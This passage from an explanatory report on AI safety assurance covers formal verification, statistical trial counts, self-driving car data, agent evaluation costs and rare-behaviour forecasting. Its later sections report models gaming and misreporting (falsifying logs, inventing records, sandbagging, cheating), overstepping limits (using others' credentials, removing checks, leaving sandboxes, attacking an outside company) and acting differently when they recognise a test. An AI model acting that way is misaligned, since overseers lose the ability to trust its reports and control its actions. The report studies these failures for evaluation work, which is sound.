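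People are difficult to model for another reason. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an AGI. They propose listing possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. The formula for the cart does this by assuming that people may walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second. This approach reduces performance. If the engineers also allow for runners, the cart has to keep nearly twice the distance and may hardly move in a busy aisle. For an AI that talks to people, requiring safety for everything a listener might do would probably rule out almost every sentence.

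Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, accurate enough world models must be possible too. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could be good enough at prediction to be dangerous without giving anyone a model they could audit. A planner needs to predict the results of the plan it chooses and can correct mistakes on the way, while a verifier has to cover everything that might happen, using a model that people can check.

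Every other safety method also depends on assumptions about the world. A world model makes these assumptions explicit, which does not make them more likely to be true but does make them easier to check. An outside engineer can dispute a stated figure, such as 2 metres per second, more easily than an assumption implicit in a network's training data.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a British government programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed £59 million to it in 2024 and put Dalrymple in charge. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits, for example while they balanced an electricity grid or planned clinical trials. According to The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’*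 (2024), ARIA intended to demonstrate a scalable proof of concept in one domain by the end of the programme. It also hoped to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

ARIA has since changed the plan several times. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million award for specialised machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems such as energy and transport, and moved its main demonstrations to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, was that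 developers had made risky AI openly available, which the original plan had assumed they might not do.

Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, succeeded Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the revised plan, published in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, Ammann considers an international consensus on gatekeepers less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making formal verification much cheaper, and is due to end in late 2027.

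ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) call for proposals offers £20 million for a new experiment in which three to six teams will use AI to build and formally verify security software, and a separate team will attack it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks for building and verification, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete and that the assumptions behind a proof may fail in use. The design is useful because the attackers can look for these faults, which a proof assistant can't detect. A typical team will have two to four people and up to £200,000 for computing in each cycle. That is far more than the xv6 project spent on AI subscriptions, so ARIA evidently expects much heavier use of agents.

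Results so far are mostly preparatory. ARIA funded 22 projects on the mathematics of world models and specifications, of which 15 are still active. The projects are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of the necessary languages. A team studying pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for applicants does not yet name the teams. ARIA has not reported a working AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee in any physical domain.

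ARIA's changes are weak evidence against guaranteed safe AI, because ARIA attributed them to speed and urgency and did not report that the approach had failed. But they mean that the programme's main demonstrations will avoid the hardest part of the proposal. Software needs the simplest world models, so success there would show little about models of patients or cities.

### Where good models exist

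Engineers design digital circuits to follow a simple model in which every signal is a 0 or a 1, and they keep the physical parts within the limits where that model works. Even so, chip designers usually prove only the smaller blocks correct and test the whole design by simulation. Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical hardware effects that the proofs did not cover.

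Access rules suit proof even better, because both the rule and most of what it governs are inside the computer. ARIA's call excludes what remains outside: attacks that trick staff, exploit wrong settings, tamper with suppliers or measure a device's physical emissions. ARIA estimates that attacks on software behaviour alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would not prevent the other 60–70%.

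Engineers know the equations that govern a power grid and already have numerical limits for its frequency, voltage and current. They don't know tomorrow's demand or which line a storm will bring down, so the model has to cover a range of possibilities for both. Ammann thinks a direct proof about a neural network that controls a grid may be infeasible, and proposes a certificate instead. One kind of certificate, a Lyapunov function, gives every state of the grid a number that is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If the controller always makes this number fall, the grid moves back towards the desired state after a disturbance. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a verifier then only has to confirm that the number always falls. Confirming this is still hard for a large grid, but easier than predicting every possible sequence of events.

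Open-ended advice has neither a good model nor a clear specification. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a medical AI whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as its world model. That specification describes what a patient would want, but a verifier could not use it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, since the harm depends on countless facts about the world. Ammann suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to what it would have been if the AI had done nothing. That works for a cart, which can stay parked, but for advice, someone would have to predict what the person would have done without it.

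If developers replace "harm" with something measurable, such as the number of injuries reported, an AI that tries hard to lower that number might discourage people from reporting injuries. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't remove the difficulty, because even unlimited data on those choices can fit different sets of preferences.

Research is harder still, because its purpose is to find out things that the model doesn't yet contain. Ammann proposes verifying that scientific models are consistent, not that they are correct. This can expose contradictions between two parts of a climate model, but the parts could agree and both be wrong.

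### Costs paid once and costs that recur

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that formally verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall because developers can reuse specifications and methods, but must repeat a full set of tests for every new AI system. This is largely true of the cart. Its makers write the formula and prove the checking program correct once. They can then replace the planner with a better one without redoing the proof, because the proof does not depend on the planner.

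Other costs recur at different intervals. Each new type of cart needs measurements of its brakes and sensors. Each warehouse needs a survey of its floors, blind corners and how people move there. Somebody has to repeat part of the survey when the loads change or staff start using scooters. The checks and monitoring use some computing power for as long as the cart runs.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable may take the most calendar time. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to take part, and faster proof software would not shorten a public consultation. Once made, the decision can apply to every cart in the country.

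A general-purpose assistant benefits much less from reuse. Its developers can use the same proof tools and a few fixed rules, such as which files it may open, for all its work. But giving medical advice and planning a chemistry experiment need different definitions of harm and different models of the world, so the developers would have to repeat that work for almost every new kind of request, while the cart's makers do it once per warehouse.

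## How many trials a low failure rate requires

Developers can test a general-purpose assistant by giving it tasks and having someone judge each result. This avoids much of the work that a proof requires, because they do not need to model the human body or define every harm in advance. However, the number of tasks limits what they can claim.

### The trial-count formula

Suppose a system fails each task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent, so failing one makes failing another no more or less likely. The chance that it passes *N* tasks in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough tasks that a system failing at rate *p* would pass them all only 5% of the time:

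(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a system that runs continuously, hours replace tasks as the unit of testing.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 tasks | 2,995 tasks |
| 1 in a million tasks | 2,995,731 tasks |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years on a single unit |

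Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement to about 4.6/p trials. At 95% confidence, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit passes the test one time in twenty. Neither percentage is the probability that the system is good enough.

The test also rejects many systems that meet the limit. A system that fails half as often as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of completing the trials without a failure, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74% chance. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system must fail about 1/58 as often as the limit allows.

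### After a failure

If testers allow one failure, they have to make both "no failures" and "one failure" unlikely for a bad system. For small *p*, the condition is

e^(−Np) × (1 + Np) = 0.05

which gives N ≈ 4.74/p. A single failure therefore raises the requirement by 58%.

| Failures seen | Testing needed | For 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/p | 3.0 million tasks |
| 1 | 4.74/p | 4.7 million |
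| 2 | 6.30/p | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.75/p | 7.8 million |
| 10 | 16.96/p | 17.0 million |

Testers have to choose the number of allowed failures before the test starts. If they plan three million tasks, see one failure and then extend the test to 4.7 million, a bad system gets two chances to pass, and its overall probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

The table also assumes that nobody repairs the system. Developers who find a failure usually want to fix it, and the earlier successes then belong to a different version. If they retrain a network, they may need to test the new version on another three million tasks.

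### Ultra-high reliability

Some safety-critical systems need a failure rate below one per billion hours. Demonstrating this would take 34 years with ten thousand units running continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. They also rejected two ways around the problem.

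One way to reduce the testing required is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the lengthening intervals between failures as programmers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need an excessive amount of testing. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the majority can outvote a version that makes a mistake. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But programmers make similar mistakes on difficult cases, and confirming that joint failures are this rare would take billions of hours of testing. Yudkowsky's suggestion of using a second AI to inspect the first has the same weakness. Training the second AI on different data may help, but multiplying the two error rates still wouldn't reliably predict how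 often both fail.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They note that requirements for very low failure rates often lie at or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and even more often beyond what they can demonstrate. A clean record proves little by itself. If someone starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and updates that belief using Bayes's rule, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of lasting another million.

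Official standards reflect this difficulty. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Aviation authorities rely largely on rules about how developers write and check software.

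### Evidence from before the test

The most reasonable reply is that engineers know something about a system before they test it. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one researcher argues that the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence engineers already have, since nobody would develop a self-driving car without first taking many precautions.

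Suppose that engineers are 90% confident that their system fails once in ten million tasks, and the only alternative they consider is that it fails once in a million. After about 830,000 tasks without a failure, Bayes's rule lowers the probability of the worse rate from 10% to 5%, which takes little more than a quarter of the three million tasks in the formula. If they start out only 50% confident, they need about 3.3 million tasks without a failure to reach the same 5%.

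Prior evidence can therefore greatly reduce the testing required, but the reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure. For conventional software, that figure might come from a proof or from the record of similar products built in the same way. Developers of a new kind of AI system have less evidence for it, because an earlier model's record may not apply to one with new abilities.

### Self-driving cars

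Engineers can also count normal use as further testing if they are willing to release the system before proving its failure rate. Self-driving cars are the best-documented example. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated the necessary distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years. Injuries are more common, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same test for injuries would take only about 3.9 million miles without one.

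Showing that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers takes many more miles if the improvement is small. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 55 deaths and the safer cars in about 44. The second number has a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing.

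Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but the record includes a death. *Data*, an article on the news site Tucson.com, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was killed by another vehicle. RAND's benchmark counts deaths regardless of fault, so this one raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and a second would raise it to 578 million. Counting only deaths caused by the self-driving car would give a different answer, so testers have to define a failure before they start counting.

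The data on less severe crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82% reduction, which implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Human drivers at the national average would have been involved in only about three deaths over those 271 million miles.

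These are the company's own figures. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, who also work for Waymo, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurers' research body, covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes of all kinds per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic reports, however, that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

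The comparison depends on the choice of human drivers. Waymo's figures come from city streets, and the company raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human benchmark includes old cars, so newer equipment such as automatic emergency braking may explain part of the difference. Even with these doubts, the evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries is good, but collecting it took hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and it still doesn't settle RAND's question about deaths.

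### Three million agent runs

An AI developer who wants to rule out a failure rate of one in a million tasks needs about three million runs without a failure. If each run takes eight hours, that comes to 24 million agent-hours, or more than 2,700 years for a single agent. But developers can run copies of the agent in parallel, and 30,000 copies would finish in 800 hours, or about 33 days. A developer who can pay for enough computers could therefore avoid nearly all of the wait.

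Researchers have already done this on a smaller scale. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They used hundreds of virtual machines at once, which reduced the time from weeks to hours. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, breaks down the leaderboard's prices by benchmark. The last column multiplies the median price by three million:

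| Benchmark | Median price per task | Highest price per task | Three million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | $3.26 | $32.00 | $9.8 million |
| GAIA (research questions) | $0.85 | $17.14 | $2.6 million |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | $0.44 | $3.61 | $1.3 million |
| USACO (programming puzzles) | $0.18 | $0.90 | $0.5 million |

A large AI company could afford these amounts, but most of the tasks are much shorter than eight hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, includes some longer tasks. RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, allows up to eight hours on one to six high-end graphics processors. At the survey's rental price, the processors cost $20 to $120 per attempt, so three million attempts would cost $60 million to $360 million, not counting the model. In PaperBench, where agents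 try to reproduce published research in 12-hour runs, the model alone cost about $400 per paper, so three million attempts would cost about $1.2 billion.

Existing ways to save money on evaluations don't help much with rare failures. Ndzomga found that keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved removes 44–70% of tasks and still ranks agents in nearly the same order. But this method discards the tasks that agents almost always get right, which are the ones needed to find a one-in-a-million failure.

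Testers also can't save effort by repeating a few tasks many times. According to the cost survey, one agent solved 60% of customer-service tasks in a single run, but only 25% when it had to succeed in all of eight runs. If every run had an independent 60% chance of success on every task, the agent would solve only 1.7% of tasks eight times in a row. The agent evidently handles some tasks reliably and others badly, so running one task three million times would reveal little about the rest. The three million tasks have to vary as much as the system's real work does.

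### Judging the results

Someone or something has to judge whether each run succeeded. If people spent ten minutes on each of three million results, checking them would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 person-years. Human review is already a problem in programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the limiting step at Anthropic.

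Automatic judges are faster but also cost money. In PaperBench, a cheap AI judge costs $66 per paper, while a stronger one would cost about $830, twice as much as the run it judges. Simple scoring rules can also be badly wrong. On the original airline benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to inspect the records of their runs and found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online and others had paid for flights with the wrong credit card.

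When failures are rare, the judge has to be extremely accurate. If it misses half of all failures, three million clean results support only a limit of two in a million, so testers need six million to support a limit of one in a million. If it wrongly reports a failure once in a thousand runs, three million runs produce about 3,000 false alarms, and people have to check every reported failure to find the few real ones. The developers also need to know how often the judge misses a failure, which they can measure only if they already have examples of failures.

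### Forecasting rare behaviour

Testers can get more information from each task by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such measurements to predict behaviour in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They point out that tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day.

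The method relies on the *elicitation probability* of a query, which is the chance that the model's response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, so a single response would probably look safe. Forecasting takes four steps:

1. Draw a sample of queries from those the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability of each one, either by collecting many responses or by calculating the probability of a particular harmful response directly.
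3. Take the ten riskiest queries and fit a curve to their probabilities.
4. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected in use.

If *q(n)* is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the curve is

−ln q(n) = C / nᵏ

where the test data determine *C* and *k*. The formula comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 22,000, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 3,000. Then −ln q has fallen from 10 to 8, a factor of 0.8. Two more tenfold steps reduce it to 5.12, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about once in 170 attempts.

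Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the queries. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is. Their method still made some very large errors, and its average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.7, or a factor of about 50.

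In most of these experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, they sampled whole responses and looked for a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query would produce that ingredient more than half the time. They also forecast how often different background instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers, but only on multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what an agent does in practice.

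For long tasks, repeated sampling reduces the number of runs saved. Estimating probabilities for 1,000 eight-hour tasks from 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs, a thirtieth of the three million needed for a direct test. But 100 runs will usually miss a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts, and the method cannot extrapolate if nearly every estimate is zero.

The forecast also assumes that the riskiest test queries lie on the same curve as the much rarer ones. A model that misbehaved only in response to one particular signal could break this assumption, because queries without the signal might show no gradual increase in risk. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test. They also assume that the queries in use resemble those in the test, but attackers who adapt to the model have good reason to send different ones.

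## Testing for conditions that have not been met before

Three million runs without a failure can support a limit of one in a million, but only for tasks like the ones in the test. Real use also includes situations that nobody thought to test. If these make up a share *w* of all use, the overall failure rate is

P(failure) = (1 − w) × p + w × q

where *p* is the failure rate on tasks like those in the test and *q* is the rate in unfamiliar situations. More trials lower the limit on *p*, but they give no direct evidence about *q*. In the worst case *q* is 1, which means that the system fails every time it meets something new. If *w* is one in a thousand, the limits at 95% confidence are:

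| Runs without a failure | Limit on *p* | Limit on the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 0.1001% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1000001% |

Going from three million runs to three billion hardly changes the overall limit, because almost all the remaining risk comes from *w* × *q*.

Most systems would not fail in every unfamiliar situation. If one situation in 1,000 were unfamiliar and the system failed in 1% of those, the overall failure rate would be about one in 100,000, but developers would need evidence for the 1%. To support an overall limit of one in a million, they could use six million test runs without a failure to limit the failure rate in familiar situations to half of that. They would then have to show that the system fails in no more than one in 2,000 unfamiliar situations. They can't measure that rate directly,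 because a situation stops being untested once they test it. They can test a wider variety of situations so that fewer are unfamiliar, or limit the damage when something new happens, for instance by having the system stop and ask a person.

Developers also have to estimate *w*. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating how often something new will turn up. The chance that the next task is of a new kind is roughly the share of past tasks whose kind has occurred only once. If 3,000 of three million recorded tasks are the only ones of their kind, about one in a thousand future tasks will be of a new kind. The method assumes that people will keep using the system in the same way, and someone has to decide when two tasks are of the same kind.

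### The untested flight path of Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Engineers had taken the unit from Ariane 4, with practically the same software. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a smaller format. On Ariane 5's path the number grew too large to fit, and the unit shut down, as its specification required after such an error. The backup unit ran identical software and failed at almost the same moment.

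The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets it kept running into the flight so that ground crews could quickly restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, which they did once, in 1989. The engineers presumably kept it to avoid changing software that worked. They identified seven numbers whose conversion could cause such an error, but protected only four of them to save computing capacity. They believed that the other three either could not grow too large or had a wide safety margin. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against Ariane 5's flight path, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's requirements.

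The unit's supplier tested it rigorously, in some respects under harsher conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. The supplier could have run that test on the ground by rotating the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that such a test would have exposed the fault.

The Ariane 5 project could also have found the fault in simulations of the whole flight, but these replaced the two measuring units with software stand-ins, though they used many other real components. The team had considered including the real units by mounting them on a moving table, which was accurate but expensive, or by simulating all their input signals, which was cheaper. It chose the cheaper method, then dropped the plan in 1992. Either method would have run the complete software that failed. Ariane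 4's successful flights could not have revealed the fault, however many there were, because none followed Ariane 5's path.

### Ways of reaching untested conditions

A simulation needs a model of the system's surroundings and a list of situations to run in it. Building the model takes skilled labour, but each run takes only computing time, so engineers can try far more conditions than they could in reality. Ariane's team simulated equipment failures and unusual atmospheric conditions as well as normal flights. Like a proof about a world model, a simulation misses anything the model leaves out. Ariane's simulations missed the faulty routine because the stand-ins did not include it.

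Stress tests put a system under deliberately harsh conditions, which for an AI model are usually tasks that tempt it to misbehave. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the tests for GPT-6.2 check whether agents get around explicit refusals, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. People have to think of each temptation and turn it into a realistic task. OpenAI often writes such tests after seeing a failure, so they cover known dangers better than unknown ones.

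An automated search can test situations that people haven't thought of. OpenAI gives "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes a task or its environment, observes the model's response and uses it to choose the next attempt. These searches have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, trying to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. A search can find failures that random sampling would almost never produce, but it can't measure how often they would happen in use, because the auditor chooses the situations. An unsuccessful search may only mean that the auditor wasn't good enough.

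Another approach is to copy real work as closely as possible. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. If the task involves tools, a second language model simulates their responses, using a snapshot of the files and a record of what the tools originally did. This covers a wide range of real tasks without anyone having to write them. But the conversations reflect what people asked of earlier models, so they miss work that people will hand over only once a model can do it.

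Copying new work is more expensive. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research, and scored 2 and 1 out of 6. Because the questions were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers, but few people were qualified to judge the agents' work. Even at $2,000 each, 3,000 such tasks would cost $6 million, and each would need an expert to grade it.

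The last method is to release a system in stages, first to a few users or with few permissions, and to extend access if nothing goes wrong. This requires monitors and staff who can respond to what they find. In July 2026, OpenAI described doing this with a model that works on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

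Staged release is slow because each stage has to last long enough to reveal problems. An early stage of 10,000 tasks has only a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in a million tasks. Monitors can also miss failures, and a company's own researchers use a model differently than its customers do. Failures during a stage have real consequences, so the method is suitable only if the developers can recover from them. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include security notifications and turned off the alerts. OpenAI could correct the mistake, but a tester would probably not have thought of that misunderstanding in advance.

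### Models that recognise tests

A rocket component behaves the same way whether or not engineers are testing it, but an AI model may not. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can change how the model behaves. A model might behave well because it expects to be graded, or badly because it thinks the test has no real consequences. If a model behaves differently in tests, all real use is partly unfamiliar, so *w* in the formula may be close to 1.

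In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, put OpenAI's reasoning model o3 in situations that gave it a reason to deceive. In one, o3 had to fix software that nobody could fix, and the researchers checked whether it falsely claimed success. In another, it had to record measurements above a permitted limit, and they checked whether it falsified the log. In a third, it learned that a high score on a test would prevent its release, and they looked for deliberately wrong answers. o3 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test of alignment, and the researchers found that such reasoning affected how often it misbehaved.

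In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers looked for the origin of these remarks. They examined a part of o3's training that aimed only to make it more capable and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which o3 described the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The researchers also measured "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the situation the model has been given. They compared the model at a late point in this training with the version that OpenAI released:

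| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misbehaviour, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately answering wrongly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The change in the first row may be a real improvement from the training that came in between, or o3 may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about grading while still acting on them. The researchers could not yet tell which. On the impossible software task, metagaming hardly changed, falling from 62.1% to 58.3%.

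Newer models are better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts from a collection of 413 tests and 333 real conversations, and asked them which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about testing without being asked. A model could also hide its ability by answering dishonestly.

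A November 2026 study by OpenAI researchers compared behaviour in tests and in real use more directly. The researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, and looked for similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. Surprisingly, they respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

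Models' beliefs about what the test measured may explain this. When they correctly guessed that it measured whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, they succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The test cases matched real ones only approximately. Still, the results are evidence against correcting for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave better in tests. Models that scored higher in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for comparing models even though its absolute numbers were wrong.

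The real-use figures are much higher than those in the metagaming study, where researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses. But those samples came from ordinary traffic, while the November study selected situations that resembled a test. The two studies also covered different models and used different definitions.

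Anthropic noted in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 does not always put its awareness of being tested into words, so Anthropic also looks for this awareness in the model's internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the results for several models. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because nobody can use the 43% to adjust the test results without knowing the direction and size of the effect.

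Anthropic estimated how test awareness affected the behaviour of an earlier model, Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal signals associated with that awareness. The model then cooperated somewhat more often with misuse and harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Its behaviour in real use might therefore be worse than in tests. Alternatively, Anthropic suggests, the model may consider whether it is in a test as part of recognising misuse, and would do the same with real users.

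### New abilities and full stakes

Each new model can also make earlier evidence out of date. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an experiment on two Anthropic models, using a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of attempts, and in 53% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by its successor, Fable 5.2, from 34% to 7%. Results from Fable 5.1 would have suggested that the line made little difference, but a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have found about a fifth of the cheating that happened without it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

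OpenAI's long-running model is another example. Its persistence made it useful but also gave it more opportunities to do things it shouldn't, some of which had been missed by tests for models that worked for shorter periods. Developers therefore have to replace tests as well as repeat them. OpenAI warns that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so developers have to make tests realistic again for each generation, which probably gets harder.

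For some actions, no realistic test is acceptable. A space agency can launch a rocket without a crew and accept that it may explode, but AI developers have no equivalent way to find out what a system would do if it had a real chance to take control of the computers it runs on. They may not be able to undo a failure if the chance is real, and the system may notice if it is fake. Developers can offer smaller temptations and extrapolate, but a system that behaves well only because it expects to be watched could pass all of these tests and still misbehave when it believes no one is watching.

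### When tests reach real systems

Realistic tests can also harm organisations that have not agreed to take part. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached outside organisations' systems during misconfigured tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the containment work that followed. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It restricts what each model can do, isolates its work in virtual machines and blocks the whole group of computers from reaching the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so engineers can find gaps. OpenAI also monitors all internal use of models with access to tools, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal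 use and again before public release.

All this takes engineering labour and computing power, and OpenAI says its new requirements also slow its releases, though it does not say by how much. Containment also makes realistic tests harder. Many agents will use the internet in their work, so a test without it differs obviously from real use. Engineers can build copies of websites and online services, but must keep them consistent enough that the model doesn't recognise them as copies.

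### Measuring long tasks

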